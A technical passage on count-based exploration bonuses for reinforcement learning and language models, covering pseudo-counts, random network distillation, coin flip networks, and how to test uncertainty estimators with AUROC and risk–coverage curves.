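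A pseudo-count that is too high does more harm than one that is too low. In Ali Taïga and colleagues' analysis, pseudo-counts at a quarter of the true counts double the bonus and quadruple the upper bound on the number of poor steps. If pseudo-counts are four times the true counts, the bonus halves and exploration can fail, because the agent may stop trying an action before it has enough evidence.

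### Three requirements

*Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Lobel, Bagaria and Konidaris, 2023) lists three restrictions that the derivation places on the density model.

First, the density model's probabilities must sum to one over all possible inputs. This excludes many strong models, such as those that give only relative scores with an unknown scale factor, which can change when the model is updated. Suppose the true count is 100 out of 10,000, so one more example should raise the probability by about 1%. If the scale factor also rises by 1%, the pseudo-count is about 49. If the factor falls by 1%, the score goes down and the pseudo-count is negative. An ordinary language model meets the requirement because its probability for a text is a product of next-token probabilities that each sum to one.

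Second, the probability the model assigns to an input must rise whenever it trains on that input again. Bellemare and colleagues call such a model learning-positive. If the probability stays the same, the pseudo-count is infinite and the bonus is zero. If it falls, the pseudo-count is negative and its square root is undefined. The probability can fall when an update to a neural network overshoots the best weights.

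Third, the model must make exactly one update for each visit. The table shows what happens when it doesn't. In every row, the agent has seen the input once in 100 observations, and the density model stores exact frequencies except where its update overshoots.

| Training before and between the two readings | $p$ | $p'$ | Pseudo-count |
|---|---|---|---|
| One update on the input | 1/100 | 2/101 | 1 |
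| Three updates on the input | 1/100 | 4/103 | 1/3 |
| One batch with the input and 63 unrelated ones | 1/100 | 2/164 | 4.5 |
| Eight passes through the old data, then one update on the input | 8/800 | 9/801 | 8 |
| One update that overshoots | 1/100 | 0.9/100 | −9.9 |

If the model takes $k$ updates on the input instead of one, the pseudo-count is the true count divided by $k$, and the bonus is too large by a factor of $\sqrt{k}$, or 1.7 in the second row. In an ordinary batch, the other examples also change the model before $p'$ is measured. For an input seen 10 times in 100, the batch in the third row would lower the probability from 10/100 to 11/164 and make the pseudo-count negative.

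Replaying stored data, as in the fourth row, inflates the count because the model treats each repeated example as a new visit. Engineers normally want replay because a network trained only on its latest experience tends to forget what came before. They usually draw the stored examples at random, so the inflation also varies between inputs.

Even with one update per visit, the learning rate has to fall at the right speed. Bellemare and colleagues analyse a simple density model that moves a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards each new input. On seeing $x$, its probability for $x$ becomes $p + \alpha(1-p)$, and the formula gives

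$$N = p\,\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}.$$

If $\alpha$ is $1/(n+1)$, the pseudo-count equals $pn$, the true count. If $\alpha$ stays at 0.001, it equals $999p$. An input that makes up 1% of the agent's experience then has a pseudo-count of about 10 whether the agent has seen a thousand inputs or a billion, so its bonus never disappears.

### One example at a time

On the hardware assumed earlier, reading the reference model's weights takes 100 times as long as the arithmetic of a forward pass on one token. Updating the model on a single very short example therefore leaves most of the accelerator's arithmetic capacity idle.

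Each chip runs more efficiently on longer inputs, but the updates still have to happen in sequence. An update on a 500-token answer takes $2.1 \times 10^{14}$ operations, or 0.21 seconds. A reinforcement learning run that generates a trillion tokens would produce two billion such answers, and updating on them one by one would take 13 years. With batches, a thousand copies of the hardware could split the work and finish in about five days.

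This conflicts with how developers now train agents. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) note that the hardest tasks seem to need huge amounts of experience from many copies of the environment running in parallel, and that pseudo-count methods are hard to scale up this way.

### Montezuma's Revenge

Pseudo-counts became well known through Montezuma's Revenge, the game on which Osband and colleagues tested their random priors. Its first level has 24 rooms full of traps, and most earlier agents scored close to zero.

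Bellemare and colleagues used a density model called CTS (context tree switching), which predicts each pixel from up to four of its neighbours. CTS models images crudely, but it works by counting, so it learns quickly and suits the derivation. They gave the game-playing network DQN a bonus of $0.05/\sqrt{N+0.01}$. After 50 million frames, the agent had visited 15 rooms and averaged 2,461 points, while an agent without the bonus had visited two rooms. The average rose to 3,439 points after 100 million frames, or about 19 days of continuous play, and one run consistently reached 6,600.

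Ostrovski, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models*, asked whether a better density model would improve exploration. They replaced CTS with PixelCNN, a neural network that predicts an image pixel by pixel. They had to shrink it from 15 blocks of layers to two, because they needed to evaluate it twice and update it once at every step of the game. They trained it on single frames, in the order the agent saw them.

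The network learned best with a fixed learning rate of 0.001, which breaks the rule on how fast learning should slow down. Ostrovski and colleagues therefore imposed a decay by hand. For a whole image, $p'$ is tiny, so the pseudo-count is approximately

$$N \approx \frac{1}{e^{g}-1}, \qquad g = \ln p' - \ln p.$$

They multiplied the gain $g$ by $0.1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the total number of updates so far, and set negative gains to zero. The result is no longer a count in the original sense, because an input with a gain of 5 gets a pseudo-count of 200 if it first appears after 10,000 updates and 2,000 if it first appears after a million.

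The method still worked well. The table shows the highest scores over 150 million frames, averaged over three runs. The scores without a bonus come from earlier work.

| Game | DQN without a bonus | With CTS | With PixelCNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 3,706 | 2,514 |
| Private Eye | 147 | 8,359 | 15,807 |
| Venture | 163 | 82 | 1,356 |
| Gravitar | 473 | 498 | 859 |
| Solaris | 3,483 | 2,864 | 5,502 |

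PixelCNN achieved a higher maximum score than CTS in 52 of 57 games, but not in Montezuma's Revenge. With a larger bonus, some PixelCNN runs on that game peaked at 6,600 points, though larger bonuses could also make training less stable. Because the learning rate never fell, the bonus for some events, such as entering a different room, never quite disappeared. Ostrovski and colleagues think this helped because the lasting bonuses acted as milestones that the agent learned to return to.

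The scores also depended on how the agent learned from the bonus. DQN normally passes a reward back one step at a time, and an exploration bonus can fade before it reaches the actions that led to it. Both teams therefore mixed in the total reward the agent collected by the end of the game. Ostrovski and colleagues found that in the hardest games, neither this change nor the bonus helped significantly alone, but together they led to rapid progress.

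### Random network distillation

Random network distillation, mentioned earlier as a way to recognise unfamiliar images, doesn't need a density model. Burda and colleagues designed it for exploration. The predictor learns to match the output of the frozen random network, the target, on inputs the agent encounters. The predictor's squared error on a new input is the exploration bonus.

The error tends to be low on inputs like those the predictor has trained on. Burda and colleagues checked this by training a predictor on many images of the digit 0 and a varying number of images of another digit. The more images of the other digit it had trained on, the lower its error was on new images of that digit.

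A prediction error can also be high because the outcome is random or because the predictor isn't flexible enough. Random network distillation avoids both problems, since the target always gives the same output for the same input and the predictor can have the same design as the target. Burda and colleagues also tested an agent rewarded for errors in predicting features of the next frame. In Montezuma's Revenge, this agent ended up moving back and forth between two rooms, because the game sometimes repeated the previous action at random and the agent could never predict whether its next step would take it through the door.

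The method doesn't need normalised probabilities, and the predictor can train on ordinary batches. This allowed Burda and colleagues to run 128 games in parallel, for a total of 1.97 billion frames.

| Agent in Montezuma's Revenge | Frames | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| DQN with CTS pseudo-counts | 100 million | 3,439 |
| PPO without a bonus | 1.97 billion | 2,497 |
| PPO with bonus for errors in predicting the next frame | 1.97 billion | 400 |
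| PPO with random network distillation | 1.97 billion | 8,152 |
| The same with 1,024 parallel games | about 16 billion | 10,070 |

The average human score is 4,753. Adding the bonus to PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, more than tripled its score. The comparison with pseudo-counts is less direct because the CTS agent used a different algorithm and about a twentieth of the frames.

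Novelty was not always useful. Once the agent had collected all the rewards it could reliably get, it often kept jumping back and forth over a moving skull. Burda and colleagues suggest that such dangerous situations are hard to reach and so remain rare in the agent's experience.

For a large language model, the two approaches need very different amounts of compute. The table compares a density model as large as the reference model with random network distillation on the reference model's features. It assumes a trillion tokens of text, divided into 500-token answers, and target and predictor networks with 10 million weights each.

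| Account | Density model | Random network distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Extra training compute (operations) | 4.2 × 10²³ | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ |
| Extra memory for weights | 140 GB | 40 MB |
| Extra compute per token scored (operations) | 1.4 × 10¹¹ | 8 × 10⁴ |
| Extra delay | 0.28 seconds per answer, one answer at a time | under 1 millisecond |

A smaller density model would reduce the compute, but it would still have to train on one answer at a time. Random network distillation on the backbone's features has the same weakness as small heads, since it can't distinguish answers that have the same features.

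### How fast should the bonus fall?

Lobel and colleagues object that random network distillation does not determine how fast the bonus should fall with repeated visits. The error is a distance with no natural unit, and how fast it falls depends on the details of training.

To illustrate the problem, suppose every visit to an input triggers one update, which removes a fraction $\eta$ of the predictor's remaining error. After $n$ visits, the squared error is $(1-\eta)^{2n}$ times its starting value.

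| Visits | Count bonus, $1/\sqrt{n}$ | Squared error, $\eta = 0.1$ | Squared error, $\eta = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.0000000007 | 0.13 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | practically 0 | 0.000000002 |

Neither learning rate reproduces the square-root rule. The error falls exponentially because the target has no noise, so the predictor could in principle learn the correct output from a single visit. When estimating an average reward, by contrast, each further observation cancels out some of the remaining noise.

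To work around this, Burda and colleagues trained the predictor on only some of the data when they ran more games in parallel, so that the bonus would fall at the same rate as before. They also divided the bonus by a running estimate of its scale. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (Fang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) found that Burda and colleagues' method gave significantly different bonuses to inputs with the same number of visits.

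In *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference*, Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that, in the idealised case of infinitely wide networks trained to convergence, half the predictor's expected squared error on any input equals the variance of a deep ensemble of networks with the same design. A predictor with $K$ outputs estimates this variance as precisely as $K+1$ separate networks. With 512 outputs, the standard error of the variance estimate would be about 6%, compared with 71% for an ensemble of five. They also show that changing the target network can make the errors match the exact Bayesian posterior for such networks.

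The proof doesn't resolve the objection about decay. It assumes a fixed dataset and a predictor that matches the target perfectly on all of it, so the error is zero for any input in the dataset, whether it appeared once or a thousand times. Zanger and colleagues leave open what happens when data keep arriving, as they do for an exploring agent. Unlike real networks, the infinitely wide networks in the proof also don't learn new features during training.

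Fang and colleagues address the decay by adding noise to the target. Each time the agent visits an input, they draw the target output from a normal distribution with a fixed mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The best prediction after $n$ visits is the average of the $n$ draws. The bonus is the squared distance between the prediction and $\mu$, so for the best prediction its expected value is $\sigma^2/n$. With $\sigma = 0$, the method reduces to random network distillation. Coin flip networks, which Lobel and colleagues introduced in 2023, use the same principle with random labels of plus or minus one.

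The $1/n$ rule holds only if the predictor has fully learned the average. Otherwise, the bonus depends partly on training. Fang and colleagues also use the squared distance rather than its square root, so their bonus falls as $1/n$, which is too fast for the usual guarantees. In Montezuma's Revenge, their method scored 8,239, compared with 5,494 for random network distillation in the same study. The advantage may depend on the training settings, since Burda and colleagues had reported 8,152 for random network distillation.

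A test on a language model suggests that a known rate of decay may not be decisive in practice. *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026) trains Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B on problems whose answers a program can check, and adds a bonus for novel solutions. One of the bonuses it compares applies the uncertainty formula from *RewardUQ*'s Bayesian linear head to a solution's features, using past correct solutions as the data. This bonus generalises the square-root rule, because it would equal $1/\sqrt{n+1}$ if each solution had exactly one active feature, as in the three-language example. The paper averages scores over five sets of mathematics problems.

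| Training | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Standard method (DAPO) | 45.6 |
| Standard method with four times as many steps | 47.3 |
| Bonus for distance from the 16 nearest past solutions | 47.4 |
| Bonus from the square-root formula | 48.1 |
| Bonus from random network distillation | 48.9 |

Random network distillation did best, although its rate of decay has no theoretical basis. It beat the square-root formula by less than one point on a single small model, which is not enough to establish that it is the better choice.

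## Counting by coin flips in large language models

The coin flip network of Lobel and colleagues estimates counts without a density model. It learns to predict random labels, and its predictions shrink as an input occurs more often. The method has four steps:

1. Each time an input occurs, the program flips $d$ coins and stores the results with the input, as a list of plus and minus ones.
2. A network learns to predict the stored list from the input, with squared error as the loss.
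3. An input that has occurred $n$ times has $n$ lists, which usually differ. The prediction with the lowest squared error is their average.
4. The program squares each entry of the prediction and averages the squares. The result estimates $1/n$, and its square root is the exploration bonus, $1/\sqrt{n}$.

The $1/n$ comes from the way random signs cancel. Let $x_1,\dots,x_n$ be the flips of one coin over $n$ visits, and let $z$ be their average. Then

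$$\mathbb{E}[z^2] = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_i\sum_j \mathbb{E}[x_i x_j] = \frac{n}{n^2} = \frac{1}{n},$$

because each $x_i^2$ is always 1 and the product of two different flips is zero on average. With three visits, for example, all three flips agree a quarter of the time, which makes $z^2$ equal to 1. Otherwise $z^2$ is 1/9. The expected value is $\tfrac14 + \tfrac34\times\tfrac19 = \tfrac13$.

A single coin gives a poor estimate because after three visits it can only yield 1 or 1/9. The variance of the estimate after $n$ visits is $2/n^2 - 2/n^3$, and averaging over $d$ coins divides this variance by $d$. Lobel and colleagues use 20 coins.

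| Visits | Expected mean square | Standard error with 20 coins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.333 | 0.086 |
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.030 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.003 |

At high counts, the standard error is about 32% of the estimate, the same relative error as a variance computed from 21 ensemble members. Any random labels with mean zero and variance one would give the right expected value, but coin flips give the least noisy estimate. After one visit, the standard error is zero with coin flips and would be 0.316 with normally distributed labels.

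This removes all three restrictions on density models. The network doesn't output probabilities, so its outputs don't have to sum to one. The count comes from the size of a single prediction rather than from a change after an update, so a training step that overshoots can make the count inaccurate but never negative. The program draws labels once per visit rather than once per update, so training repeatedly on a stored example doesn't change the average of its labels. Developers can therefore use ordinary batches and replay old data.

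### New inputs and rare ones

Networks often output values near zero for inputs unlike their training data. Here an output of zero would imply an infinite count, even though the input is new. Lobel and colleagues therefore add the output of a frozen random network, as Osband and colleagues did for ensembles, and scale it so that a new input starts with a count of about 1.

The frozen network can't count by itself. When Lobel and colleagues replaced every coin flip with a zero, some inputs seen once still got a high bonus, but inputs seen more than once got almost none.

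Rare inputs also need extra training. An input that has occurred 1,000 times appears in random batches 1,000 times as often as one that has occurred once, even though the rare input matters more for exploration. The program therefore samples inputs more often if their estimated count is low or if it has rarely trained on them. Without either addition, the bonuses were accurate only for inputs seen more than about five times.

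The program also has to keep old examples, or familiar inputs will eventually look new again. If it never replays earlier visits, and each visit moves the prediction a fraction $\eta$ of the way towards the new labels, the mean square settles at $\eta/(2-\eta)$. With $\eta = 0.1$, the estimated count never gets much above 19, even after a million visits.

Storing everything, as nearest-neighbour methods do, would be hard for a language model. Even one set of the reference model's features for each of two billion answers would take 33,000 GB.

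### Tests in games and simulated robots

Lobel and colleagues first checked the counts in a simulated grid of 42 by 42 squares, which the agent observed only as images. After 100,000 steps, the coin flip network's bonuses closely matched the true $1/\sqrt{n}$. PixelCNN's pseudo-counts had the wrong scale and gave squares visited once the same bonus as squares visited 25 times. Random network distillation followed the trend better than PixelCNN but was much noisier than the coin flip network. Its bonus also fell too fast at high counts.

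Better counts did not always lead to better exploration. On the grid, the coin flip network and random network distillation performed similarly when the agent's actions always had the intended effect, but the coin flip network outperformed random network distillation as the researchers replaced more of the actions with random ones. In Montezuma's Revenge, all the exploration methods performed about equally under the standard settings, and the coin flip network did better than random network distillation only when the game repeated actions at random more often. It also needed 160 GB of memory instead of 16 GB, because it kept 20 million examples for replay.

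The results were more favourable in simulated robot tasks with rare rewards. The coin flip network beat random network distillation on six of nine versions of the robot arm tasks and on four of five other tasks, with the largest gains on the hardest ones.

### Counting answers in preference learning

COPO (count-based online preference optimization) applies coin flips to a language model that learns from preferences. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration*, build it on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of answers without a separate learned reward. In each of three rounds:

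1. The current model writes a new answer to each prompt.
2. A small reward model ranks it against two existing answers, and the best and worst become a training pair.
3. A coin flip network trains on the current model's answers. It is a small head with 32 hidden units and 20 outputs, attached to the frozen features at the end of each answer.
4. The language model trains on the preference pairs, with a bonus for giving more probability to answers that have low counts.

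Bai and colleagues considered other ways of counting, including hashing, which sorts answers into numbered bins and counts the answers in each. They rejected hashing partly because unrelated answers can fall into the same bin.

The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares a model's answers to simple instructions with reference answers and adjusts for length. Each figure is the best of the three rounds. SELM is another exploration method for preference learning.

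| Starting model | Online DPO | SELM | COPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 22.19% | 24.25% | 27.21% |
| Llama 3 8B | 33.91% | 34.67% | 35.54% |
| Llama 3 8B, a fifth of the data | 28.16% | 29.25% | 31.80% |

COPO's lead on Llama was larger when data were scarce, as one would expect if the bonus helps the model find answers that the dataset lacks. The comparison is imperfect because COPO trained LoRA adapters while the other methods updated all the weights. But with a tenth of the usual bonus, COPO's best score on Llama with the full data was only 33.76%, about the same as online DPO's, so the bonus probably accounts for most of the gain.

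The bonus may also reward length. In Zephyr's last round, the average answer grew from 1,655 to 1,739 characters and the length-adjusted win rate fell slightly. Bai and colleagues suggest that longer answers can earn the bonus because they differ from earlier ones. Without the length adjustment, COPO's final win rate on Llama was lower than SELM's (32.94% against 34.78%).

### Adding uncertainty along a chain of reasoning

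COPO counts whole answers. *Count Counts* (Zhang et al.) introduces MERCI, which counts every token in a chain of reasoning and combines the results using the uncertainty Bellman equation.

In reinforcement learning, the value of an action is the reward expected from then on. Uncertainty about this value normally has two sources, since the agent may not know the rewards or what its actions will lead to. When a language model reasons without outside tools, the second source disappears, because adding a known token to a known text gives a known result. If errors in the estimated rewards of different steps are independent, their variances add up:

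$$U(s,a) \le \mathrm{Var}[\hat r(s)] + \mathbb{E}\big[U(s',a')\big].$$

Here $s$ is the text so far, $a$ is the next token, $\hat r(s)$ is the estimated reward at this step, and $U$ is the variance of the estimated value. The last term is the expected uncertainty from the next step onwards.

MERCI then assumes that the variance of the reward at each step is proportional to $1/n$, where $n$ is the step's pseudo-count. The uncertainty of the whole chain is the square root of the summed variances. Adding up a $1/\sqrt{n}$ bonus for every token would give a much larger figure. For 400 tokens with a count of 100 each, the variances sum to 4 and their square root is 2, while the bonuses sum to 40.

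The smaller figure is correct only if the errors are independent. If all 400 estimates were wrong in the same direction and by the same amount, their standard deviations would add up and 40 would be correct. Neighbouring tokens often have similar features, so the correct figure is probably between the two.

In practice, MERCI divides the sum by the length of the chain before taking the root, so the example gives 0.1 whether the chain has 400 tokens or 4,000. This reduces the incentive to write long answers, but the result is an average uncertainty per token instead of the total in the equation. MERCI then compares the answers to the same question and gives extra credit only to those with above-average bonuses. The counts affect which answers get this credit, but the developer sets its overall scale.

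Zhang and colleagues tested MERCI by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with two common algorithms, GRPO and DAPO. They measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ answers is right, and mean@k, the average share of right answers. They averaged both measures over six sets of mathematics problems, with $k$ between 8 and 256.

| Training | Pass@k | Mean@k |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 65.8% | 40.5% |
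| GRPO with MERCI | 67.4% | 42.2% |
| DAPO | 66.9% | 42.2% |
| DAPO with MERCI | 69.0% | 44.9% |

The 65.8% appears to be an arithmetic error, since the six scores it averages have a mean of 65.2%. The gain in pass@k over GRPO is therefore 2.2 percentage points instead of 1.6. But all of that gain comes from solving four more problems across two 30-problem competition papers, and the other four sets show a slight net loss. The mean@k results are stronger evidence, because the score rose on all six sets with both algorithms. MERCI also improved accuracy in writing database queries, for example from 74.7% to 78.0% over GRPO on a type of database outside the training data.

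### The filters

The raw bonus did not work well alone. Zhang and colleagues found that it was highest on unusual lines of reasoning, but also on specialised terms and on Python code that the model wrote but could not run. They therefore added three filters. The first keeps only the 30% of tokens with the highest bonus in each answer, the second drops isolated tokens, and the third removes material unrelated to solving the problem, such as repetition, needless code and rare characters.

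| Version, trained with GRPO | Pass@k | Mean@k |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 65.2% | 40.5% |
| MERCI without the third filter | 63.8% | 38.9% |
| MERCI without the other two filters | 65.6% | 41.2% |
| MERCI with summed standard deviations | 66.2% | 41.9% |
| Full MERCI | 67.4% | 42.2% |

Without the third filter, the model did worse than with no bonus. The developer has to decide what counts as irrelevant, which the pseudo-count can't determine. The choice between summing variances and summing standard deviations, which is central to the theory, made a smaller difference.

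### Is the overhead minimal?

Zhang and colleagues write that the benefits of the coin flip network come "with minimal compute overhead". The head is small, but it is attached to the second copy of the language model described earlier, and that copy doubles the memory needed for weights.

In a reinforcement learning run, the second copy adds 25% to the computation if training updates only its head, and about 75% if training also updates the copy's own weights. It adds little delay, because scoring a finished answer is quick, but it takes up considerable memory.

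The extra computation may still be worthwhile. When Zhang and colleagues trained with GRPO alone for 260 steps instead of 120, mean@k rose only to 41.0% and pass@k fell to 61.6%. MERCI did better on both measures after 120 steps.

Attaching the head to the model that is already running takes less computation. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing*, do this with a linear head of 20 outputs, which would need only 163,840 weights on the reference model. Their method, LPC-MCTS, still runs each segment of text through the model again to get its features. The last column of the table shows what a developer could save by keeping the features from generation instead.

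| Account | MERCI's second copy | Linear head, text processed again | Linear head, features reused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra training compute (operations) | 1.4 × 10²³ to 4.2 × 10²³ | 1.4 × 10²³ | 10¹⁸ |
| Extra memory for weights | 140 GB | 0.3 MB | 0.3 MB |
| Extra compute per token scored (operations) | 1.4 × 10¹¹ | 1.4 × 10¹¹ | 3.3 × 10⁵ |
| Extra delay for a 500-token answer | 0.07 seconds | 0.07 seconds | negligible |

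In the 2026 experiments, work related to the coin flip head took 5.5% to 6.7% of search time, almost all of it to extract features. Training took up to 20% longer than with ordinary tree search. A separate frozen copy does have the advantage of fixed features. The features of a model in training keep changing, so a familiar step may come to look new.

### One count for many wordings

LPC-MCTS uses pseudo-counts to guide a search through possible solutions. Monte Carlo tree search builds a tree of partial solutions and repeatedly chooses which branch to extend. It usually picks the branch with the highest value of

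$$Q + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N_{\text{parent}}}{N_{\text{branch}}}},$$

where $Q$ is the branch's average result so far, each $N$ is a number of visits and $c$ sets the strength of exploration.

Two branches of text can express the same idea in different words. Ordinary search counts them separately, so an approach that has already failed several times looks unexplored whenever the model rephrases it. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting where every poor option comes in $m$ equivalent versions, the total loss from trying poor options eventually becomes $m$ times as large with separate counts as with a shared one. For example, with a shared count, the theory predicts that a search of 10,000 tries will include about 74 tries of an option whose average reward is 0.5 below the best. If that option has five wordings and each is counted separately, the predicted total rises to about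 370.

LPC-MCTS replaces the visit counts with pseudo-counts from the coin flip head. In one geometry problem, two branches that continued the same algebra had counts of 11.8 and 12.5, while a branch that tried a different theorem had a count of 8.5 and so got a larger bonus.

The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics competitions, with 16 answers per problem.

| Counts used in training | Counts used when answering | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
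|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 27.83% | 62.13% |
| Learned | Ordinary | 29.00% | 63.79% |
| Learned | Learned | 32.79% | 66.50% |

The total gains were 4.96 and 4.37 percentage points. On seven sets of questions that required looking up information, two other models gained less, at 2.26 and 1.71 points. Zhang and colleagues attribute the smaller gains to narrower search trees, which have fewer branches to share a count.

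Most of the improvement in mathematics came from using the learned counts when answering. But the head is frozen then, so a branch's count doesn't rise when the search visits it again. The proof assumes counts that rise with every visit, so it doesn't explain this part of the gain. The frozen head instead gives each step a fixed score for how unfamiliar it was during training, and the search favors unfamiliar steps.

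The counts also capture similarity of ideas only weakly. Their closeness had a rank correlation of 0.25 to 0.36 with similarity in the text's meaning, as measured by separate models. After 16 updates on one branch, the count rose by an average of 5.5% for another branch with the same approach and fell by 3.2% for a branch with a different approach. The direction is right, but the rise is small, since a count of 10 that was fully shared between branches would have risen by 160% after 16 more visits.

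### Does novelty measure uncertainty about reward?

All three language-model methods treat the reward of an unfamiliar input as uncertain. This is correct in the simplest case, where each answer's reward is unrelated to the others. In that case, as with the game actions earlier, the variance of an average of $n$ noisy ratings falls as $1/n$. Bai and colleagues use a version of this result to justify COPO's bonus.

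It also holds, with a broader meaning of "count", if the reward is a weighted sum of known features. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) notes that theoretical work on such problems replaces counts with confidence sets in feature space. Lobel and colleagues show that a linear coin flip network, trained to convergence on features $\phi_i$, has an expected squared output of

$$\phi^{T}\Big(\sum_i \phi_i\phi_i^{T}\Big)^{-1}\phi$$

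for each coin. Apart from the prior term, this matches the variance from the Bayesian linear head when the data are individual ratings. A linear coin flip network is in effect an ensemble of 20 small heads trained on pure noise. It estimates the same quantity with 163,840 weights on the reference model, whereas the full matrix has 67 million entries.

However, preference data don't fit this description, because preferences depend only on differences between rewards. Suppose people have compared answer A with B 100 times and C with D 100 times, but never A or B with C or D. All four answers have a count of 100. If each reward has a prior variance of 1 and each comparison measures a difference with noise of variance 1, the difference between the rewards of A and C still has a variance of about 1, down from 2 before any comparisons. Treating each count as 100 separate ratings of that answer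 would give 0.02.

For mathematics problems, a program that checks the final answer gives the same result every time, so one check removes all uncertainty about that answer's reward. The $1/n$ rule would still assign the reward a quarter of its original variance after four checks. MERCI also assigns uncertainty to the reward at every intermediate token, although the system gives no reward until the answer is complete. Lobel and colleagues caution that a $1/\sqrt{n}$ bonus may not suit tasks without randomness.

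One can defend the rule by applying it to partial solutions. The model completes a partial solution differently each time, so estimating its chance of success takes several attempts. If that chance is $p$, the variance of the estimate from $n$ attempts is $p(1-p)/n$, which falls as $n$ grows. But for the same $n$, the variance is about 25 times larger when half the attempts succeed than when 1% do, while a pseudo-count would be the same in both cases.

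Count-based bonuses can also reward randomness. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) analyses a problem with four possible observations and a bonus of $1/\sqrt{n+1}$, where $n$ is the number of times the agent has already made that observation. The total bonus grows without limit whatever the agent does, although the average per step falls to zero. By the same formula, an agent earns about 394 over 10,000 observations if all four occur equally often, but only 199 if the same one occurs every time. An agent could therefore earn more from a source of random observations than from one that reliably gives a useful answer.

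For language models, novelty can come from features that don't affect the reward. If a system has solved a type of problem thousands of times in English, a correct solution in French may have unfamiliar features even though its reward is hardly uncertain. MERCI's third filter removes some of this novelty by hand. The opposite error occurs when an answer has familiar features but an uncertain reward, as with the legal answer that cites an invented case. LPC-MCTS makes this error more likely because its head receives only the current segment of text, without the question, so a step gets the same count whether or not it is valid for the problem.

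The experiments test whether the bonuses improve training or search, but a bonus could do that without measuring uncertainty about reward. Zhang and colleagues also trained the two mathematics models with a bonus based on the entropy of the model's output, which involves no counting. When the models answered without tree search, the entropy bonus raised accuracy over DAPO by 2.3 and 1.4 percentage points, and MERCI raised it by 1.9 points on both. The average gains are almost identical, so MERCI may help by encouraging varied answers in general rather than by identifying the answers whose rewards are most uncertain.

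## How to test a cheap estimator before relying on it

An estimator can improve a system without measuring epistemic uncertainty, so good results in use don't show what it measures. Testing it directly is difficult because nobody can observe what a model has failed to learn. *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) notes that the training data are usually unknown or too vast to search for a particular fact. It also cites a count in which 62% of studies estimated total uncertainty without separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty.

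A developer can still test an estimator indirectly, in four steps:

1. Name the decision that the estimate will serve.
2. Choose a test that matches the decision.
3. Compare the estimator, at equal total cost, with the entropy of a single model and with a larger model.
4. Add relevant training data and check that the estimate falls.

### From the decision to the test

| Decision | Test | What can mislead |
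|---|---|---|
| Withhold an answer or pass it to a person | How well the score separates wrong answers from right ones | Wrong labels for which answers are right |
| Refuse unfamiliar inputs | How well the score separates unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones | Test inputs that are too easy to recognise |
| Choose examples to label | How many labels the model needs to reach a given accuracy | Methods that also differ in how they make final predictions |
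| Explore, or distrust a learned reward | How much reward the system gains, according to an independent judge | Judging by the same reward model that the system trained on |

The decision also determines which uncertainty counts as reducible. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues give the example of asking a language model to write a post announcing a new research job. The drafts vary in length and tone. Asking the user would settle which one they want, while more training wouldn't. If the system can ask such questions, the test should check whether the estimator gives high scores to the requests where asking improves the result.

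### AUROC and risk–coverage curves

Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets six right. Two estimators, A and B, each rank the answers from least to most uncertain. The table shows whether the answer at each rank is right, and the error rate if the system gives only the answers up to that rank. Coverage is the share of questions answered, and risk is the error rate among those answers.

| Rank | A: answer | A: risk | B: answer | B: risk |
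|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0% | right | 0% |
| 2 | right | 0% | right | 0% |
| 3 | right | 0% | wrong | 33% |
| 4 | wrong | 25% | right | 25% |
| 5 | right | 20% | right | 20% |
| 6 | right | 17% | right | 17% |
| 7 | wrong | 29% | right | 14% |
| 8 | right | 25% | wrong | 25% |
| 9 | wrong | 33% | wrong | 33% |
| 10 | wrong | 40% | wrong | 40% |

AUROC is the fraction of pairs, each with one wrong and one right answer, in which the estimator ranks the wrong answer as more uncertain. The four wrong answers and six right ones make 24 pairs. Estimator A ranks the wrong answer as more uncertain in 3 + 5 + 6 + 6 = 20 of them, so its AUROC is 20/24, or 0.83. Estimator B has the same AUROC because its total is also 2 + 6 + 6 + 6 = 20.

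However, which of the two is more useful depends on how many questions the system answers. If it answers only three in ten, it makes no errors with A, but a third of its answers are wrong with B. At 70% coverage, B's error rate is half of A's. A developer who knows roughly how many questions the system should answer can therefore learn more from the risk at that coverage than from AUROC.

The prediction–rejection ratio summarises the whole curve. It divides the estimator's improvement over withholding answers at random by the improvement a perfect ranking would achieve. Averaged over the ten rows, the risk is 40% with random withholding, 18.9% with A and 11.3% with a perfect ranking. The ratio for A is therefore 21.1/28.7, or 0.74, and the ratio for B is 0.67.

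Ten answers are far too few for a real test. By a common approximation, an AUROC of 0.83 has a standard error of about 0.15 with these ten answers and 0.014 with a thousand answers in the same proportions.

### Comparing at equal cost

The entropy of a single model's predictions is the natural baseline because it takes almost no extra computation. An estimator that can't beat it on the chosen test isn't worth the computation it adds.

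The other baseline is a larger model run on the same budget. Ten forward passes through the 70-billion-parameter reference model take as many operations per token as one pass through a 700-billion-parameter model. The comparison should cover all four cost accounts, including any extra training. Developers who can't train or rent a model that large can make the comparison within a family of smaller open models. For instance, they can test an estimator that doubles the compute of an 8-billion-parameter model against the entropy of a model with about 16 billion parameters.

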